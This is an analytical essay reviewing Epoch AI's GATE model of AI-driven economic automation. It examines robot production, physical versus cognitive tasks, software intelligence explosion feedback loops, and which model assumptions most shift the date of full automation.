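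Davidson's full takeoff model is closer to having a cap, because its investment grows at rates he chose in advance. Once a strict cap on the number of chips had been reached, buyers with bigger budgets would only bid up the price of the same chips, without bringing full automation any closer. Investors' patience and early profits from automation would then matter much less than they do in GATE.

In GATE, adjustment costs use up output that people could otherwise have consumed or invested. But when buyers bid up scarce chips, much of the extra money becomes profit for the suppliers, who can spend it on new factories. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now Asia's three most valuable companies, excluding state-owned ones. If GATE counted such payments as transfers instead of losses, rapid expansion would be cheaper in the model, though the new factories would take just as long to build.

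## What if most physical work still needs people or robots?

In GATE, AI with enough chips and good enough software can do any task without a robot, including laying bricks and cleaning hotel rooms. In its launch post for the model, Epoch AI blames this simplification for some unrealistic results, such as the planner immediately putting a fifth of world output into AI.

*GATE* gives two reasons for not separating manual from cognitive tasks. Separating them would make the model take more computation to solve, and nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how productive robots would be at them. A modeller can still include physical limits by requiring a robot for each digital worker on a physical task, giving land and natural resources a share of output, or automating cognitive and physical tasks at different dates.

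### A robot for each digital worker

If robots were a separate kind of capital, the labour on a physical task would be

workers = people + the smaller of (digital workers that the chips can run) and (workers that the robots can replace)

Extra chips would then add nothing to a task that lacked robots.

Robots would also add to the cost of a digital worker. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. That is more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so the robot would cost about $7,000 per worker replaced. In GATE, a digital worker halfway along the line of tasks initially needs only about $30 worth of chips, if the training run is big enough. For a physical task at that point, the robot would cost over 200 times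 as much as the chips. The chips would cost more than the robot only in the hardest quarter of tasks.

The total cost is still affordable. If two thirds of the work done by the world's 3.6 billion workers is physical, about 540 million of these robots could do it. Their bodies would cost $16 trillion, less than GATE's planner spends on AI in the first year.

The $30,000 price is a guess at what a mass-produced robot would cost. According to Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies build few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla's target for its full-size Optimus is reportedly $20,000. At $300,000 each, the 540 million robots would cost about a year and a half of world output.

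GATE's adjustment cost would not work for robots in its current form, because it depends on the size of the existing stock and hardly any general-purpose robots exist yet.

Slow robot production would mainly delay the economic effects of full automation. A few capable robots could show that AI can do every task long before factories had built hundreds of millions of them. Slow production would affect the date of full automation only indirectly, by limiting how much early automation added to the AI budget.

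### Land, materials and energy

GATE's optional fixed factor can have an exponent, μ, of up to 0.3, which is subtracted from labour's exponent of 0.65. The table shows output as a multiple of its earlier level in two cases. The last column assumes that capital is fixed and people move to the remaining tasks.

| μ | Effective labour and capital both grow tenfold | AI does 30% of tasks without limit |
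|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

A high μ therefore makes automation less valuable from the start, even if land and materials are plentiful, because it lowers labour's exponent. This makes μ an awkward way to represent a shortage that appears only later.

After full automation, μ also limits how fast the economy can keep growing. Suppose the planner invests constant shares of output. Ordinary capital then grows at the same rate as output, g. Digital workers grow at g + h, where h is the yearly improvement in effective compute per dollar. Putting these rates into GATE's production function gives

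g = (0.65 − μ) × (g + h) + 0.35 × g

g = h × (0.65 − μ) ÷ μ

Output grows 5.5 times as fast as effective compute per dollar improves when μ is 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as fast when μ is 0.3. GATE also has ceilings on chips and software, so effective compute per dollar eventually stops improving and growth stops.

A μ of 0.3 looks high for natural resources. Binder puts mining at about 1% of output and estimates that even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth. But that share could rise if materials became scarce and were hard to do without, whereas in GATE the share stays constant.

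Binder expects oil to be the resource that runs short. He calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. The economy could use solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels, but at today's costs it would then double in nearly two years rather than about one. GATE's fixed factor represents land better than oil, because oil has substitutes, though they cost more.

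### Automating cognitive tasks first

Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling objects take far more computation than mathematics and logic, although people find them easier. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and computing power grows by 22% a year. There is then enough computing power to automate all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92 years.

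Neither date is reliable. Bara appears to use an estimate of the world's AI computing power per second as if it were per year, which makes the starting amount about 30 million times too small. His workforce is also equivalent to only 500,000 full-time employees. But the gap between the dates does not depend on either number:

gap in years = extra compute for physical work, in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

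A gap of seven orders of magnitude takes 81 years to close at 22% growth a year, or 14 years at half an order of magnitude a year. Seven orders is the widest gap consistent with the figures Bara cites, which are 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for language models and 10^15 to 10^18 for robots. The gap could be as small as two orders, which would take four years to close at the faster rate.

Bara also considers physical tasks that AI can never do. If β is the exponent of physical work in production, output grows at

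(1 − β) × growth of compute + β × growth in the number and productivity of workers

With β at 0.5 and Bara's growth in compute, the economy grows by about 10% a year indefinitely, even though people still do the physical work and neither their number nor their productivity rises. It can do so because the formula combines cognitive and physical work with an elasticity of one. In GATE, where the elasticity is below one, output would approach a limit.

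*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead models an economy in which machines can replace people's physical actions, but human thinking may remain essential. If AI can do all the thinking too, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of compute and robots. Otherwise, growth depends on making people more productive at the tasks that only they can do. In this model, growth can accelerate tenfold only under full automation.

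These two models differ on what makes physical work hard to automate. Machines have long been stronger than people, but a bricklaying robot also needs to see the wall and adjust its grip. *The Economics of p(doom)* counts this control as software, while Bara counts it as part of the physical task. If control is the main obstacle, better AI could automate both kinds of work.

### If AI did all remote work and nothing else

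Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, estimates how much work people could do entirely from home with a computer. Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a large American database of occupations, and it labelled about 34% as remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. The physical share of labour is therefore roughly 66% by tasks or 54% by wages, including some work that is not manual but must be done in person.

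Suppose AI does the 34% of tasks that can be done remotely, in unlimited amounts, and robots do nothing. If all the displaced workers move to the other 66%, each remaining task has about 1.5 times as many people as before. Under the ceiling formula with GATE's elasticity, total labour can rise by a factor of at most 2.9. At that ceiling, output doubles if capital is fixed, or rises by a factor of 2.9 once factories and equipment have grown in proportion.

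After that, adding more chips does not raise output in the model. Growth comes only from the human workforce, at 0.25% a year. The next table shows output with capital fixed, as a multiple of output before automation.

| Share of labour that is remote | Elasticity between tasks | If people move | If people stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.61 (GATE's default) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 34% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
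| 46% | 0.61 (GATE's default) | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 46% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Workers would probably move into physical work more easily than the last column assumes. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, so most workers already do some physical work in their jobs. A nurse whose paperwork was automated could spend more time with patients without retraining.

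Barnett himself expects much larger gains. He assumes half of the displaced workers switch to other tasks and the amount of remote work grows 100- to 1,000-fold. American output then roughly doubles if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 0.5, and rises more than tenfold if it is 10.

Barnett considers the high elasticity more likely, partly because American output fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, although roughly a third of workers had switched to remote work during the pandemic. This is weak evidence, because an accountant who starts working from home is still doing accounting, and the switch doesn't show that more accounting could make up for fewer builders. Barnett acknowledges a similar explanation, that many people in offices were already doing work that could be done remotely. He argues that automation would still have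 a large effect in that case, because there would be more remote work to automate. That supports a larger remote share but leaves the elasticity unknown.

His other evidence comes from a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested about 4. But skilled workers include surgeons and electricians, whose work isn't remote, so these estimates are only a rough proxy for the elasticity he needs. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that the calculation also assumes that remote tasks largely overlap with those AI can automate.

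GATE's lack of robots may explain less of its enormous investment than Epoch AI suggests. Potlogea and Ho modelled a planner that saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, which is close to Barnett's 34%, and it still invested about 15% of output. The planner might invest much less if it were certain that people would keep doing physical work, but Potlogea and Ho did not test this.

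### How fast robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a way past the physical limit. AI first directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automated factories build more robots and factories, whose numbers double about once a year with current physical technology. Eventually, extremely small machines do the building.

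GATE does not include AI-directed labour, since its AI replaces people at a task without making them better at it. Such labour could raise the ceiling on output considerably. In the example with 34% remote work, total output could rise tenfold if people became about 3.5 times as productive at physical tasks and capital kept pace. That is a large improvement for work such as nursing or plumbing, where even a person with perfect instructions is limited by how fast they can work with their hands.

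Binder estimated the speed of the robot stage from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His calculation has four steps:

1. He starts with the materials, energy and equipment that each of about 400 industries uses, and how quickly the equipment wears out.
2. He replaces human labour with robots and computing power, and adds the cost of producing them.
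3. He finds the mix of industries that grows fastest if the economy reinvests all its output.
4. He adjusts for construction time, resource depletion and consumption.

The resulting economy doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If it reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months. Even if robots and computing power cost ten times as much, it doubles in just over two years.

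Today's economy could not grow that fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with a simple case where investors divert some output to an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of output, and in about twelve if they divert only 0.1%, because exponential growth makes up for most of the smaller initial investment. In his more detailed model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

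Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Production of more established kinds of robots has doubled every 10 to 16 months. If factories made 10 million humanoids in the first year and then expanded at that pace, they would take five to seven years to build the 540 million needed for the world's physical work, assuming none wore out.

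The robots would also need chips. Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which works out to about one H100 per robot. The 540 million robots would therefore need the equivalent of 540 million H100s, at least 30 times as many as the AI industry had sold by early 2026. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, reaching that number would take nearly four years, even if robots got every chip. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so the wait could be far longer, or there could be no wait at all.

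Readers of Binder's series argued that it may be hard to double production of advanced chips every year. He replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that investors can compensate for long lead times by building more factories, but he admitted that he had not studied chip production in detail. His reply is reasonable for an economy that has already adapted to rapid growth. It is much weaker for the first few years, when the chip factories and the machines to equip them do not yet exist.

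Another objection is that some tasks will always need people. Binder answers that if people must do one task in 20, production can still grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. The ceiling formula gives the same number if workers can move between tasks but more of one task can't make up for less of another. However, if people must still do the 66% of tasks that aren't remote, the formula allows output to grow only 1.5-fold. His answer therefore works only once robots can do nearly everything.

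Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. According to a note with the Effective Altruism Forum's repost, an industrial explosion is possible on Binder's analysis, but the analysis shows very little about how likely it is. Binder assumes that AI can already control robots well enough to replace people. His doubling times start from that point and don't give a date for reaching it.

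### One date or two

Binder expects AI to be able to automate physical work soon after it automates remote work. He thinks an AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, already has the spatial reasoning and real-time control it needs to operate a robot. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have also used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery.

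Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which he attributes to the cost of the human operator. The machines may also have been slower or clumsier than human hands, in which case better AI would solve only part of the problem. Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but this doesn't show that they can work as quickly and reliably as a person in an unfamiliar building.

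The date for full automation therefore depends on how the model treats physical work. The next table uses GATE's default thresholds, includes the gains from longer inference, and assumes that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year from the start of 2025.

| Assumption about physical work | Years to automate all remote work | Years to automate all work |
|---|---|---|
| Remote tasks are the easiest ones in GATE | 8 to 10 | 17 |
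| AI that can do all remote work can also control robots | 17 | 17 |
| Physical tasks need 100 to 10 million times as much compute | 17 | 21 to 31 |
| Some physical tasks always need people | 17 | Never |

In the first row, GATE's threshold covers all work, and remote tasks are the easiest 34% to 46% to automate. That ordering is doubtful, since some remote work, such as advanced research, is probably harder to automate than sweeping a floor. The other rows treat the threshold as the requirement for remote work alone, which is also plausible because Cotra based her estimates partly on the computation in the human brain and did not include the cost of a body.

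The two meanings also make published dates hard to compare. Davidson's median of 2043 covers only cognitive tasks, so it should be compared with the middle column. A forecast for all work based on his model would have to add the time needed to make robots capable. That could be almost no time if Binder is right, or more than a decade if the gap is as wide as the widest in Bara's evidence.

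## What changes when AI also does AI research?

Software can improve without new factories or robots, so in principle it could improve much faster than the physical economy. This can hardly happen in GATE, because its planner pays for research out of economic output. Making software a hundred times more efficient within a year would take about 700,000 times the starting research budget, or more than 30 times the world's output, even if ideas got no harder to find.

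Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers find GATE far too conservative for this reason. These critics expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE effectively rules this out, because software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%.

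The critics treat AI systems as the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI that is better and faster at research enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI. The loop can run on a fixed stock of chips, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

In GATE, a dollar of research spending currently buys the same research effort however efficient software has become. The model would include this loop if the planner spent that dollar on running AI researchers, because the dollar would then buy twice as many of them each time software efficiency doubled.

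### The condition for acceleration

The condition follows from Jones's research law. Let S be software efficiency and R the research input, and leave out the ceiling on software for now:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to S. Writing R = kS, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of S = θ × k^λ × S^(λ − φ)

Growth speeds up as software improves if the returns to research, λ/φ, exceed 1. If they are below 1, each improvement slows the next one down.

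Modellers can estimate the ratio from history. When software improves at a steady rate while research input grows, the growing input must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so

λ/φ = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional test is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. If they have, progress should accelerate explosively once better algorithms do the research.

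### One body of evidence, two answers

For software, the figures in *GATE* give a λ/φ of 0.4/0.32 = 1.25 for research labour and 0.14/0.32 = 0.44 for research spending. Both ratios draw on Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who estimated how past software progress responded to research.

Epoch AI derived φ from the ratio for labour, so the 1.25 is an input to GATE's calculation, not a separate finding. Epoch AI then discounted λ for rising research prices but left φ at 0.32.

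When software efficiency doubles, a developer needs 1.74 times as much research labour to keep it improving at the same rate. If AI does the research, the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, which is more than enough, so progress speeds up. A developer who has to buy research at GATE's exchange rate needs 4.9 times the budget, and better software doesn't provide the extra money.

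The discount for money makes sense when companies compete for a limited number of human experts, but much less sense for copies of an AI system running on chips that a company already owns. The same evidence therefore leads to acceleration in one model and a slowdown in the other.

The smaller φ in GATE's online documentation raises the ratio for spending to 1.25 as well. But software would still accelerate only if research budgets grew at least 0.8 times as fast as software efficiency, and GATE ties those budgets to the economy.

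A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee a rapid explosion. The next table starts from GATE's initial rate of software progress, 70% a year, and leaves out the ceiling. In the first and last rows, research input grows in proportion to software efficiency.

| Assumption | Speed of progress after a tenfold improvement | Years to a ten-thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (λ = 0.4) | 1.2 times the initial speed | 9 |
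| Constant speed | unchanged | 13 |
| Research money (λ = 0.14) | 0.7 times the initial speed | 34 |

GATE limits how far software can improve, and this limit would cancel even the acceleration in the first row. After a tenfold improvement, feedback raises the growth rate by a fifth, but getting closer to the limit lowers it by a quarter.

### Models that begin with automated research

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson assume that AI can already do all the work of AI development. They compare the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers, and conclude that software has probably improved faster. On this evidence, they think the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce far better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

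*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds to this analysis the initial speed-up when AI takes over research and the distance to the limits of software. The initial speed-up can matter more than the later acceleration. If automation immediately multiplied research input by ten, progress in the table's first row would become 2.5 times as fast, and the nine years would shrink to less than four.

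*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of the returns to software research, including two by Ho and Whitfill:

| Field and source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
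| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The chess estimate casts some doubt on GATE's ratio of 1.25. GATE's λ of 0.4 comes from chess, where the data were by far the best, but the returns estimated from chess alone are too low to sustain an acceleration.

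### Loops through chips and the economy

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips and helps to produce more chips. It puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements based on qualitative arguments. Chip production is the most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is also the only loop that has to wait for new factories.

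Davidson and colleagues model how these feedback loops combine. Research in one sector also makes research in others more productive, and growth explodes if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation that assumes AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. The simulation doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all software research.

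*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight co-authors, applies this approach to AI development. The strength of a loop is the product of the responses along it. In an invented example, 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.4%, 1% more revenue buys 1% more computing power for training, and 1% more computing power for training raises capability by 0.5%. The strength of this loop is 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and a third loop, through buying computing power for research, has a strength of 0.2, the three add up to 1.1. Progress then accelerates because the total is above 1, although each loop alone is too weak to sustain this.

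Adding up the feedback loops inside one company may still miss feedback between organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

### What AI companies report

AI companies published several measurements of AI's help with research in 2026. The following are all self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them:

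- Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company published this in April, in its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
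- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these shows how much faster research itself has become. More lines of code may not lead to more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much AI the company uses, not what it achieves with it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive in early 2025.

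### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and his co-authors used the fourfold estimate to test whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. Their condition for the software loop is

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the first term to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third to 6.5, which means that a tenfold improvement in software adds about 15 points. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

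Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If their productivity has quadrupled since then, each point has added about 9%. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to increase more than elevenfold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough, though they appear to be getting stronger.

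The 9% probably overstates the gain in research effort, because AI speeds up people's work but doesn't provide more computing power for experiments. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models. If labour is a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the paper's 9% but above the adjusted 3%. The conclusion therefore looks reasonable as an average for the period since early 2025. It may not hold for the newest models, because a point gained recently probably helps researchers more than one gained two years ago.

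### From the speed of automation to a condition

Eth and Davidson's question arises only once AI can do all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI asks what would happen if the share of research tasks that need people kept shrinking but never reached zero. He finds that AI must become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do and must also learn to do more tasks, and that both must happen fast enough.

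If only the first happens, the tasks that still need people limit research, just as they limit output in the wider economy. If only the second happens, developers have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In each case, the test is whether the returns exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of AI efficiency ÷ growth of research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research input) = 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

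All the growth rates are yearly and continuously compounded. The efficiency figure is estimated mainly from the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, and growth in research input is estimated from staff numbers at AI companies.

Nobody outside the AI companies can directly measure the human share of research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

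The capability result holds even if tasks substitute for one another less easily than Tadepalli assumes. Tadepalli uses GATE's elasticity of 0.61, but with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the capability returns would still be about 1.9. The analysis is weaker in assuming that real research resembles METR's test tasks and that only a task's length makes it hard for AI.

The efficiency result is much more sensitive to its inputs. If research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency returns would fall to 0.84. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything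 else in the model.

### Experiments, training time and scale

A research workforce of millions might have little to do without chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments.

This could reverse the result from GATE's labour figures. Suppose researchers and experimental computing power contribute equally, so doubling only the number of researchers raises research input by 41%. The ratio of 1.25 then falls to 0.63, and progress slows. But if better software also doubles the number of useful experiments each chip can run, the ratio returns to 1.25.

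Eth and Davidson make a similar reply, pointing out that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, and they expect this to continue. They give the same answer to the objection that training a new system takes months. Existing evidence on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments is inconclusive.

The reply also assumes that improvements work at a fixed scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) accounts for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on larger scale. If future improvements are like this, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that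 suit large training runs because they expected to have more computing power each year.

Another objection is that AI may be good at only some kinds of research. It does best where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly AI learns the harder kinds of research.

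### How far software alone could go

Faster software progress might not speed up full automation by as much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the economy. AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms while a shortage of suitable data holds back its broader abilities. GATE has no such distinction, because any gain in effective compute moves AI further along a single sequence of tasks.

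Even on that assumption, the outcome depends on the software ceiling. The largest training run at the start of GATE's simulation is 8.3 orders of magnitude smaller than the one needed for full automation, once longer inference is included. If AI researchers reached the default ceiling overnight, they would supply four of those orders. Chips would have to provide the other 4.3, which would take nearly nine years at half an order of magnitude a year. But GATE allows ceilings from a factor of 50 to a factor of 10^8. Reaching the lowest ceiling overnight would save only three or four years, while software gains up to the highest could almost achieve full automation without any more chips.

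## Which assumptions move the date of full automation most?

An assumption in GATE can affect the date of full automation by changing how much effective compute AI needs or how fast that compute grows. Measuring both in orders of magnitude shows roughly which assumptions matter most. Except where a source reports them, the figures below come from simple arithmetic on GATE's settings, not from running the model.

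### The distance to full automation

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations, and full automation takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The planner can cover more than two fifths of that distance before anyone makes a new chip or improves an algorithm:

| Step | Orders of magnitude covered | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10.8 |
| Let AI run for longer on hard tasks | 2.5 | 8.3 |
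| Use a year of all existing AI computing for one training run | 2.3 | 6.0 |

The last step is possible because the largest training run used only 0.5% of the 10^28 operations that Epoch AI assumes existing chips could perform for AI in a year. The planner loses little by moving the rest of that compute into training, since running more AI adds almost nothing to output at first.

In the model, AI begins to take on new tasks when its capability reaches 10^30.6. A training run of 10^28, helped by longer inference, has a capability of 10^30.5 and needs only about 14% more compute to reach that threshold. Software progress alone would make up the difference within a few months, which helps explain why automation starts so quickly.

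Epoch AI's reasoning for this starting point suggests a much later date. *GATE* notes that a decade of growth at current trends would increase the largest training run by five orders of magnitude, to about 10^30.5. It sets the start of further automation near that level, partly because other researchers expected AI to affect many jobs within a decade. But the calculation leaves out longer inference and the chips that a planner could move into training. Together these add 4.8 orders of magnitude almost immediately, so the planner can reach the starting point within about a year rather than ten.

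### What covers the remaining six orders

The rest has to come from better software, better chips at the same price, and a larger stock of chips. Software can contribute a factor of up to 10,000 and hardware efficiency a factor of up to 100,000. Without progress in either, the final training run would need chips worth $10 quadrillion at the initial list price, or about 90 years of world output. If software improved as much as it can and chips got no better, the run would need $1 trillion worth of chips.

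Progress slows long before it reaches a ceiling, so each source's contribution depends on how long the process takes. The next table divides the six orders of magnitude among the sources for four possible dates. It assumes that research budgets grow just fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, that the stock of computing power grows by the same percentage every year, and that all chips train a single system in the last year. The chip bill includes GATE's adjustment cost.

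| Years to full automation | Orders from software | Orders from hardware efficiency | Orders from more chips | Chip stock at list price | Chip bill in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | $6.5 trillion | $130 trillion |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $2.3 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 15 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | $0.6 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 20 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | $0.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

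Reaching full automation in 12 years instead of 15 makes chip spending in the final year eight times as large. In this range, doubling chip spending brings full automation forward by only about a year. Waiting costs less because better software and hardware keep reducing the number of chips required.

The table leaves out training compute from earlier years, which would shorten the wait slightly, and the chips needed to run AI workers, which would lengthen it.

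### Changing one assumption at a time

Epoch AI said in its documentation that, in its experience using the model, the most important settings are the threshold, the FLOP gap and the returns to hardware and software research. It said it planned to publish a sensitivity analysis later.

The next table repeats the arithmetic, changing one assumption at a time. The first column gives the standard values, which together lead to full automation in 15 years. The other values are the ends of the ranges in GATE's paper, except for spending.

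| Assumption | Favourable value | Unfavourable value | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (10^36.5) | 10^33 | 10^41 | 4 to 79 |
| Orders of inference that replace one order of training (2) | 1 | 4 | 6 to 22 |
| Software ceiling (10^4) | 10^8 | 50 | 13 to 27 |
| Chip spending in the last year ($3 trillion) | $24 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 12 to 20 |
| Chip adjustment cost (exponent 4, timescale 2 years) | 3, 1 year | 5, 4 years | 13 to 20 |
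| Hardware ceiling (10^23) | 10^25 | 10^21 | 15 to 16 |

The 79-year estimate is probably too long, because by then AI would have been doing many tasks for decades, and a much richer world could spend more than $3 trillion on chips. With $30 trillion, the wait would be about 50 years. The threshold still affects the date far more than anything else in the table.

The amount of inference compute needed to replace training compute has the second-largest effect on the date, although Epoch AI does not list it among the most important settings. According to *GATE*, evidence suggests that one or two orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The default is two, the cautious end of that range. If the true figure were one, longer inference would replace five orders of magnitude of training compute instead of 2.5.

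A low software ceiling delays full automation by 12 years, while a high one brings it forward by only two or three. Software hardly approaches a high ceiling in the time available, so raising it further makes little difference. Raising it to 10^12, the highest value the documentation allows, would bring full automation forward by less than one more year.

A steeper chip adjustment cost also delays full automation. The range of this cost in GATE is very wide in money terms, but going from one end to the other moves the date by only seven years, because a planner facing steep costs can wait for software and hardware to improve.

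### Returns to research

The progress that research spending produces depends on λ, which controls the immediate effect of a bigger budget, and on λ/φ, which also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Epoch AI's documentation cites estimates of this ratio for software from 0.5 to 3. The next table shows how long software would take to become 100 times as efficient with the default ceiling and research spending of $500 billion a year, which is 100 times GATE's initial budget.

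| λ/φ | λ | Years to a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 10.5 |
| 1.25 (default) | 0.14 (default) | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 5.4 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.1 |

Raising λ from 0.14 to 1 has a larger effect than varying λ/φ across its whole range. With λ at 0.14, spending a hundred times as much makes progress only about 1.9 times as fast, so even a planner willing to spend very heavily can't buy rapid improvement. With λ at 1, the planner can buy a hundredfold improvement in about 14 months.

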